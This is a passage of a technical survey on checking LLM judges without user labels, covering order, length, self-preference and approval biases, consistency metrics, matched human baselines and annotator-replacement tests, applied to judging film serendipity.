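Checking a judge against the film survey requires users' answers, which most researchers do not have. Researchers can find some faults without them by changing something that should not matter, such as which of two films the prompt lists first, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge prefers film A when A comes first and film B when B comes first. The films and the user are the same both times, so if one film really is the better surprise, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. On such pairs, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, the judge's accuracies in the two orders add up to one. If the judge flips on a share $f$ of all pairs, then over both orders

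$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

A judge that reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs is right at most 80% of the time, because one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing which verdicts are wrong.

Consistent verdicts prove much less about a judge than inconsistent ones do. A judge that gives every film a 2 never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always picks the film with the longer title. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when asked the same question again (a reliability of 0.992), but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. A judge may also give very regular verdicts because it reduces a hard question to a simple rule. *Judge's Verdict* raises this possibility about four judges whose agreement with human raters was unusually high.

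### Order of presentation

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, reversing the order changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. These summaries were very similar. Among 16 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the median rate of such changes was lower, at 9% on Zheng and colleagues' chatbot answers and 17% on a harder benchmark.

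The position a model favours can vary between studies and prompt layouts. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but the second on 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its verdict in *BayesJudge* (2026). In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the layout of the prompt had a large effect. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. In a serendipity prompt, the user's history takes the place of the article, so the film listed next to the history may have an advantage.

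Zarei and colleagues think that judges choose by position when they can hardly tell two summaries apart. Their data do not confirm this directly, because the pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar than the others. They argue that this is because nearly all of their pairs were hard. Better support comes from an experiment, described below, in which judges contradicted themselves nearly three times as often on answers of similar quality as on answers of very different quality.

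Allowing the judge to call a tie, with no other change, increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, because a tie in one order and a winner in the other also counts as disagreement. When Zarei and colleagues also had the judge assess the summaries in writing on four criteria before comparing them, disagreement fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either change.

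Much of this improvement came from judges calling ties. They called a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of pairs and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%, compared with 47% to 76% under a plain forced choice. A judge that always answered "tie" would show no disagreement between orders. The ties may be justified, but nobody asked people whether the summaries were equally good.

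Researchers who only want to compare two recommenders can randomise the order. The bias then makes the difference between them look smaller than it is, but it favours neither recommender.

### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of the summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. This does not prove bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) also note in *JudgeSense* that the human voters in Zheng and colleagues' data chose the longer answer about 70% of the time, so a judge that does the same may be agreeing with them.

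Adding words that contribute nothing to an answer changes its length but not its content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes a test of this kind that adds the same harmless text to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for much stronger models from MiniMax.

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because their judges agreed with human voters on 79% to 85% of comparisons from the same benchmark. If the voters chose the longer answer 70% of the time and the judges' disagreements with them were unrelated to length, the judges would have chosen it more than 60% of the time, which should produce a clear correlation. The low figure may result from how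 the researchers matched lengths to verdicts across the two orders.

Zarei and colleagues address length bias by changing the summaries instead of the judge. A program counts the words in each summary and sends it back to the model that wrote it for revision until its length is close to a tenth of the article's. After these revisions, the longer summary won 57% of the time, down from 74%. Winners were only about one word longer on average, so the remaining preference probably has more to do with content than length. The revisions may also have changed the content, so length alone may not explain the whole drop.

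### Preference for the judge's own text

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, so a high win rate for its own text is not evidence of bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, conclude that much of capable models' self-preference is legitimate for this reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes removing the effect of quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference scores for the same answers.

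Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other judges as the reference. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. The measure of bias for an answer is

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

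A judge that ranks its own answer third, when the other judges rank it fifth on average, has a bias of 2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. This figure slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer up, because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes this one down in their rankings. If all eight do so equally, each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

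Shared opinions may explain this result. A model that has learned that a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it in its own answer and give a high rank to any answer that recommends it. Random error cannot explain the result, because a judge that ranked the answers at random would place its own in the middle on average, which would help models with weak answers and hurt models with strong ones. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so they do not seem to need to know which answer is theirs to favour it. The bias was also smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places, when the judges ranked simulated conversations with patients.

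Some earlier studies probably overstated self-preference. A judge is often unsure about a question it got wrong, and an unsure judge will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges voted for the replacement nearly as often, which accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The tests used older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

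Chen, Wei and colleagues report that long reasoning before the verdict reduces the harmful part of self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, although different models also share errors. No LLM wrote the films being recommended, so when judging serendipity, self-preference matters mainly if a recommender uses the judge's model or if that model wrote the item descriptions.

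### Excessive approval

Swapping the order or rewording the question cannot reveal that a judge approves nearly everything, because the judge will approve each time. Detecting this bias requires some items that should be rejected.

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLMs judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If half of 100 comments are valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would approve 48 of the valid comments and about 38 of the invalid ones, so about 86% of the feedback would appear valid. Judges may approve invalid feedback partly because its flaws are easy to overlook.

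Using several judges and rejecting feedback if even a minority of them called it invalid worked better than a majority vote, but it could not make up for flaws that most judges missed. A statistical correction based on a small set of human labels worked better still, estimating the share of valid feedback with a maximum error of 1.2%. More detailed prompts can also make judges stricter, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that such prompts do not necessarily make them more accurate.

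A researcher without survey answers can still construct a few test cases where the judge should answer "no". For example, a film already in the user's history should not count as unexpected. If a judge calls many such films serendipitous, its positive ratings of other films are weak evidence that those films are serendipitous.

### Rewording the question

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether judges give the same answer when a question is reworded. For instance, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct", and another asks whether it is "accurate". They tested 25 judges on a benchmark of 880 items.

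Judges can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated each prompt and subtracted this background noise:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between two wordings} - \text{agreement between two identical prompts}$$

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
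| Better of two chatbot answers | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The researchers considered losses below two percentage points unimportant. Only the first two clearly exceed this threshold once the analysis accounts for similarities between models from the same company.

Judges differed widely. Llama 3 8B always gave a summary the same coherence score when the prompt was identical, but it gave a different score a third of the time when the wording changed. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this instability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed a third of its coherence scores even with identical prompts, so rewording reduced its consistency by only another 5 points. This small drop does not show that the judge is stable, and Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude results from judges that give the same score to identical prompts less than 90%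 of the time.

Coherence scores change most, partly because the scale has five values. Two wordings may suggest slightly different standards for a 3 and a 4, and so move a borderline summary from one to the other. When the researchers merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Using fewer categories makes a judge more stable but discards detail. Serendipity scores from 1 to 5 probably have the same weakness, so averaging them over several wordings would be wise.

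Rewording a prompt tests a model's consistency only if the meaning stays the same, and nobody independently checked this for the prompts in JudgeSense. Keeping the meaning the same would be especially hard for serendipity. Its common definitions include "a pleasant surprise" and "both unexpected and useful", but a film can be unexpected and useful without being very pleasant.

A test of consistency can make a biased judge look reliable. The first version of JudgeSense always listed the better answer first, so a judge that replied "A" every time looked both stable and accurate. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark with the answers in both orders.

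### Contradictions across a set of answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark that tests judges without human labels. It has 650 questions, each with an easy and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote each easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every answer in the hard sets, so the answers in a hard set are similar in quality. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in each set, in both orders, and may call a tie. A complete test costs less than $7.

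Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first and answer $j$ second, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \ne -y_{ji}]$$

A judge can also contradict itself across pairs. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits its verdicts, even if each one is the same in both orders. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts one would have to change to obtain a proper ranking, with ties allowed:

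$$\text{TOV} = \min_{O} \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \ne p_{ij}]$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. In the example with A, B and C, one would have to reverse both verdicts on one pair, so the TOV is 2.

The table shows six of the thirteen judges.

| Judge | IPI: easy | IPI: hard | TOV: easy | TOV: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
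| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 2.38 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 2.45 | 6.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 44%, though Feng and colleagues give the figure of nearly a quarter for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which they call the best models. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

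TOV adds little to IPI. Every pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, so TOV can never be lower than 15 times IPI. For Gemini on the hard sets, this minimum is 3.75 and the actual TOV is 4.08. For all thirteen judges, TOV exceeds its minimum by less than one verdict per question. Most of the contradictions therefore come from pairs whose verdict changes when the order is reversed, and the remaining verdicts nearly form a ranking. Zarei and colleagues found much the same with summaries. When a judge named the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in a group of three summaries, its preferences were circular in at most 1.7% of cases.

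If the true verdicts form a ranking, TOV is also the minimum number of errors the judge made. Gemini must therefore be wrong on an average of at least 4 of the 30 verdicts per hard question. It could be wrong on many more, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score a perfect 0 on both measures.

Across the thirteen judges, those with a higher IPI tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports a similar link among eight judges. Consistency is therefore a useful hint when choosing between models, at least for questions with checkable answers. But the most consistent judge may still misjudge what surprises people, since it could apply the same wrong standard every time.

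Feng and colleagues also had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions. The students' IPI was 0.145 on the easy sets and 0.332 on the hard ones, which the researchers take as evidence that human labels are an unreliable standard. But a different person judged each order of the answers, so these figures include differences of opinion between people, whereas each LLM was compared only with itself. On the hard sets, GPT-5-Chat's judgments were inconsistent with each other more often than two people disagreed.

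Judges were more consistent when they first wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, with IPI falling by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

#### Separate scores and direct comparisons

Feng and colleagues also had each judge score every answer separately, twice, and checked whether the judge preferred the answer with the higher average score in a direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the two methods matched on 78% of the easy pairs and 42% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 69% and 33%, although its direct comparisons were the most stable.

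Ties may explain part of the gap, since judges often give two answers the same score but name a winner when comparing them. The result cannot show which method is more accurate, but it means a researcher could reach different conclusions about the same films by scoring them separately than by comparing them.

#### Removing the written reasoning

In the main experiment, the judges explained each comparison before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked only for the verdict. On the easy sets, ten of the thirteen judges became less stable, as measured by IPI. On the hard sets, seven became less stable and six more stable.

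| Judge | Easy: with reasoning | Easy: without | Hard: with reasoning | Hard: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

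The results only partly fit Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models need the reasoning on hard items and some of the strongest do not. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges, improved without reasoning. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B became much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it still reasoned before each verdict.

Reasoning may help when two answers clearly differ, for example when one contains a factual error. When they are about equally good, an early impression may decide the verdict. Most choices between two recommended films are probably closer to the hard sets, so written reasoning cannot be relied on to make a serendipity judge more stable.

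### Biases that matter most for serendipity

Several of these biases hardly apply when the prompt gives the judge one film at a time, as Tokutake and colleagues' does. With only one film, order cannot matter. Titles and genres also differ little in length, and the judge is not rating an LLM's output. Excessive approval is a more serious concern. Tokutake and Okamoto measured it directly and found that predicted ratings pushed some judges towards "yes". Three other biases are plausible, but the film and shopping studies give only indirect evidence about them.

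A judge may predict a user's reaction from a stereotype. For example, it might predict that a war film would be an unwelcome surprise to a woman who has watched ten romantic comedies. Kang and colleagues' judge did slightly worse on the shopping data when the prompt included age, gender and personality. Stereotypes could explain this, but so could the addition of irrelevant details. A more direct test would keep the history the same and change only the stated gender. But a different score would not prove bias, because tastes may differ between groups on average. Only users' own reports could show whether the judge exaggerates the difference.

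The judge may also confuse a film's general popularity with how well this user knows it. An obscure Korean thriller looks unexpected to a model trained on little text about it, but a fan of Korean thrillers may have been waiting months for it. Kang and colleagues' judge improved on films when the prompt stated each film's popularity, so it had apparently not made full use of this information before. Popularity should affect the unexpectedness score, so a change in that score is not a fault. It is a stronger sign of bias if the judge rates famous films as more useful than obscure ones that similar users enjoyed just as much.

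The potentially most damaging bias is mistaking anything unusual for a pleasant surprise. On Taobao, users rated the same algorithm most unexpected and least serendipitous. Tokutake and colleagues' judge may have made this mistake when it rated KFN's books highest, but nobody asked users what they thought of those books.

A researcher can test for this by changing an input that should affect the score. For example, the judge could rate how serendipitous an unusual horror film would be for a user who has not seen it and who gave three other horror films five stars. The researcher then changes those three ratings to one star and asks again. The film is no more familiar to her than before, but she is now much less likely to enjoy it, so the score should fall. If it stays the same, the judge is rating how unusual the film is and ignoring whether she would like it.

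## Choosing a fair human baseline when people disagree

To know whether a judge's agreement with human labels is good, researchers need to know how well a person would do at the same task. When several people have rated each item, researchers usually combine their ratings into a pooled label, such as the average, median or majority answer, and score the judge against that. Many then compare the result with the agreement between two individual raters. This favours the judge, because individual errors partly cancel out in a pooled label, which makes it easier to match than one person's rating.

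Suppose each person's score is the item's true quality plus random noise, and both have a variance of 1. Two people's scores then correlate at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}\,\sqrt{1+1}} = 0.50$$

Averaging three people's scores cuts the noise variance to a third, so one person's scores correlate with the average of three others at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}} \approx 0.61$$

An LLM judge as noisy as one person would also reach 0.61, and a researcher who compared this with the 0.50 would wrongly conclude that the judge outperforms people. A judge with twice a person's noise variance would reach 0.50 and appear to match them. The advantage grows with the number of raters, and the judge that is as noisy as one person would reach 0.65 with five people in the pool and 0.67 with nine.

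A matched human baseline removes most of this advantage. The researcher holds out one person, pools the others' ratings, measures how well the held-out person agrees with the pooled label, and repeats this for each person. In the example, the baseline is 0.61, and a judge has to exceed it to count as better than one person. Amazon's comparison of its judge with two developers did not use a matched baseline. Holding out one developer leaves only the other's ratings, so a fair test would score the judge against each developer separately.

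### Three software datasets re-analysed

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied the matched baseline to three published datasets on software. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of what a piece of code does. In another, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change, explain what changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code.

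He and colleagues took the best LLM judge from each original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They also ran three newer models. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alphas. The first column of figures shows the agreement among individual people, the second shows the matched baseline, and the rest show the judges' agreement with the median human rating.

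| Quality | People with each other | Held-out person | Best published judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
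| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

When the baseline is the agreement among individual people, the best published judge seems to beat humans at rating readability and at rating how well commit messages explain why a change was made. It trails the held-out person in all nine rows, though the gap is only 0.03 for "why" and is not statistically significant for readability.

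The matched baseline still slightly favours the judge, because the judge is compared with a label made from everyone's ratings, while each held-out person is compared with a label made from one fewer rating. This matters most for the summaries, which had only three raters each. In the example with equal noise, a judge no better than a person would score 0.61 against three people, while a held-out person would score 0.58 against two. Despite this advantage, the published judges scored lower than the held-out people on the summaries.

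He and colleagues also avoided pooling by treating the judge as one more rater. They compared its average agreement with individual people to the average agreement between pairs of people. The judges again had lower agreement in all nine rows, by similar amounts, and only the readability gap could easily be due to chance.

#### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

The LLM judges seemed to beat people on some items that people disagreed about. For example, the three raters each gave a different content score to 23 Java summaries and 68 Python ones. On these, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out person's was about zero. Matching the baseline did not remove this lead.

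Choosing items because people disagreed about them can produce such a lead on its own. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 32% of the questions. If a researcher keeps only those questions, the two people never agree with each other. A third person with the same ability must agree with one of them on each question, so her average agreement with them is 50%, and she seems far better at the hard questions even though her ability is the same.

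The reverse happens on the other 68% of questions. The two people agree on all of these by construction, but the third person agrees with them only about 76% of the time. A rater whose labels weren't used to sort the questions, whether a person or an LLM, will tend to look too good on the disputed ones and too bad on the clear ones.

He and colleagues used two controls for this. For the summaries, they held out one rater, used the disagreement between the other two to pick the disputed summaries, and then scored the held-out rater as if she were the judge. People in this role beat the baseline by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Since human raters had a larger lead, GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of superior judgement.

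The commit messages had six raters, whom He and colleagues split into two groups of three. One group's ratings decided which messages counted as disputed, and the other's supplied both the label and the human baseline. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the groups. Without any control, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating of how well disputed messages explained "why" was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. GPT-4's lead, 0.24 before rounding, shrank to 0.06 against a held-out person and to 0.03 with separate groups.

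Selection also exaggerates the judges' failures on clear items. Everybody gave the same score on these items, so the human baseline is often a perfect 1.00. When the held-out person's scores were not used to sort the commit messages, human agreement on the clear ones fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest items halved, from 0.27 to 0.13, and was no longer significant.

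#### Newer judges and a single score

Newer models did not consistently improve on the published judges. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher alpha than the published judge in four of the nine rows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did in two each. The comparison favored the older judges, because the original researchers had picked them as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models had to use the prompts written for those studies. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently stricter than people, so GPT-5.5 may still be able to tell concise Java summaries from wordy ones despite its alpha of −0.01 on conciseness.

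He and colleagues also tested two methods that combine several LLM calls into one rating, both built on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. One of them, CodeVisionary, had an alpha of 0.52 on readability, above the held-out person's 0.40. The lead was significant in one of their checks but not in the main analysis. A judge could be less noisy than one person, and averaging is a plausible way to build one. But CodeVisionary did much worse than people on most of the other qualities.

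For researchers who need one number per judge, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a judge as close to individual people as they are to each other:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i)$$

For item $i$, $J_i$ is the judge's average distance from the human ratings, $C_i$ is the average distance between those ratings, and $R_i$ is a random scorer's average distance from them. An item counts for more when people agree about it. If all five scores are equally common overall, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has no weight. A judge that gave all three items a 4 would have an HCA of 0.60.

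This weighting reduces the influence of noisy ratings, but it also discards items on which people have real and opposite opinions. A score above 1 is also not always impressive, because it is easier to reach when people agree little with each other. CodeVisionary's HCA for readability was 1.13, but the students' scores were barely closer to each other than random scores would have been.

### When one person finds several answers reasonable

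All of these comparisons assume that each person has one answer in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final, retitled version of their paper on judging without gold labels, studies what happens when a person finds more than one answer reasonable but the form accepts only one. They call this requirement forced choice. The alternative is to let people mark every answer they consider reasonable.

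For example, ten people read a sarcastic comment and decide whether it is toxic. Three think that only "yes" is reasonable, three think that only "no" is, and four could defend either. If the form makes them choose, those four give the writer the benefit of the doubt and answer "no". Two LLM judges answer the same question ten times each:

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | "Yes" when forced to choose | "Yes" is reasonable |
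|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Judge A | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Judge B finds the same answers reasonable as people do, but picks "yes" when it has to choose one. On forced choices, judge A matches people, with three yeses out of ten, while judge B seems far too strict. Suppose a site hides any comment that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic. By people's full answers, the site should hide this comment. Only judge B would hide it, so the usual comparison of forced choices favors the wrong judge.

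Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked the models both for a single answer and for all reasonable answers. When the models chose the negative answer, they differed greatly in how often they also counted the positive one as reasonable. For the fluency of summaries, the share ranged from about 10% to 53%.

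The researchers then chose the best judge according to each of several agreement measures and tested it on two practical tasks, deciding which texts to filter out and estimating how common a quality is. Judges chosen by agreement on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing all reasonable answers.

That figure is a worst case, and it depends partly on assumptions about people. The datasets contained only people's single answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". They tried a range of values based on the LLMs' behaviour. Each value applied to every item in a task, although people are presumably more torn about some comments than others. The experiment shows that forced choice can lead researchers to pick a bad judge, but not how often this happens.

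The remedies take fairly little effort. A researcher can tell raters what to do when they are torn between answers, or add a clearly defined "maybe" option. If the forced choices have already been collected, the researcher can ask people to rate about 100 items both ways, which recovered most of the benefit in the experiment. If that is impossible too, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing how often people and the judge give each answer, instead of reducing people's answers to a majority vote.

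### Testing whether a judge can replace one rater

A baseline still leaves open how close to it a judge must come. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three human raters (annotators) and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. The researcher leaves out one rater.
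2. For each item, she measures how well the LLM's label matches the remaining raters' labels, and how well the left-out rater's label does.
3. She calculates the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the left-out rater, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the LLM, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
4. She tests whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that she allows the LLM because it is cheaper.
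5. She repeats this for every rater and corrects for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the LLM matches the other raters better than the left-out rater does on 30 of 100 items, the left-out rater does better on 35, and they tie on 35. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ is 0.65 and $\rho^h$ is 0.70. The difference of 0.05 is within a margin of 0.15, but if the true difference were exactly 0.15, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the LLM about 11% of the time. The LLM therefore does not win against this rater. With 400 items and the same shares, the probability would be below 1% and the LLM would win.

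The comparison is matched because the LLM and the left-out rater are both scored against the same remaining raters. Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. With so many combinations per dataset, some may have passed by chance.

The test assumes that the remaining raters are a good substitute for the unknown truth. If all the raters share a mistake, such as calling every foreign film surprising, an LLM that makes the same mistake is more likely to pass than one that does not. The choice of margin also depends on a judgement about costs that cannot be settled from the data.

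Each rater also needs to have rated many items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used the test on a dataset in which 288 people had rated ten pairs each, which was far too little data for the tests against individual raters to be informative. The paper reported only how often the LLM matched the other raters at least as well as the left-out person did. That is a useful description, but it is not enough to determine whether the LLM may replace any of the raters.

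#### A version for raters who each see different items

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for shared raters. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and checks whether agreement within the trio gets worse, repeating this on many random samples of the items. The LLM passes if the data show that Krippendorff's alpha falls by less than a margin, by default a tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed trios need an alpha clearly above 0.56.

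The study tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a chain-of-thought prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each used whichever prompt worked best. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews. Every model failed on a dataset about loneliness, where swapping in an LLM's label lowered alpha from 0.90 among people to 0.61 or less.

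One of the datasets consists of small photographs with known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where a correct answer exists, but weaker evidence that it works for matters of taste.

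Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other, because even an LLM that answers at random can pass. In a trio with one LLM label, two of the three pairs involve the LLM. If it answers at random, those pairs agree only at chance level, and alpha drops to roughly a third of its original value. When people's alpha is 0.60, the drop is 0.40, which exceeds the margin of 0.04, so the LLM fails. When people's alpha is 0.05, the drop is about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, so the LLM can pass. In simulations, random judges began to pass when people's alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

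An LLM judge can also pass the test while ignoring a minority view. If most raters share one view and a few hold another, an LLM that always gives the majority's label will fit into most trios. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately for each group of raters, if the groups are known. If they are not, a stricter version of the test also fails an LLM that raises agreement too much. This could happen, since the LLM's label raised the average agreement in the trio in 49 of the 71 passes.

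### One valid rater for each film

Baselines that need several raters cannot be computed for serendipity as users experience it. Only the user knows whether a film was a welcome surprise to her, so if her rating is held out, no other rater is left to compare it with. Another user's answer about the same film cannot fill the gap, because it describes a different reaction. A researcher could ask many film lovers how surprising a film is in general and use the matched baseline on their answers, but that would test the judge on general surprisingness instead of the user's own experience.

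Another comparison would be to ask the same user about the same film again some weeks later and correlate her two sets of answers. This would also supply the missing figure needed to correct the judges' weak correlations for noise in the film and shopping surveys. The result may overstate her consistency, because she may remember her earlier answers and repeat them. She may also have forgotten how the film felt, and the question has to be about her original reaction because the film cannot surprise her a second time.

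The correlation between a user's two answers is not the score that a judge has to beat. If her answers are half noise, as in the example at the start, they correlate with each other at 0.50, but a judge that knew her true reaction would correlate with either of them at

$$\sqrt{0.50} \approx 0.71$$

A judge that reached 0.55 would therefore still be well short of the maximum, and would not understand the user better than she understands herself. Repeated answers show how high a score is possible, but not how well another person would do.

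The researcher can ask other people to predict the user's answer. A stranger who sees the same ten film titles as the judge is the closest equivalent of the matched baseline. The stranger and the judge predict the same person's answer from the same information, without pooling anyone's labels. The web search study that compared GPT-4o with outside raters came close to this, although GPT-4o had extra information.

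A friend of the user could make the same predictions with more information. The friend may know that the user has been waiting for a film for months, or cannot stand its director. If friends did much better than strangers and the judge did about as well as the strangers, the main obstacle would be how little the ten titles reveal about the user, and a better description of the user would help more than a better model. If friends did no better than strangers, even knowing someone well would seem to help little in predicting what surprises them.

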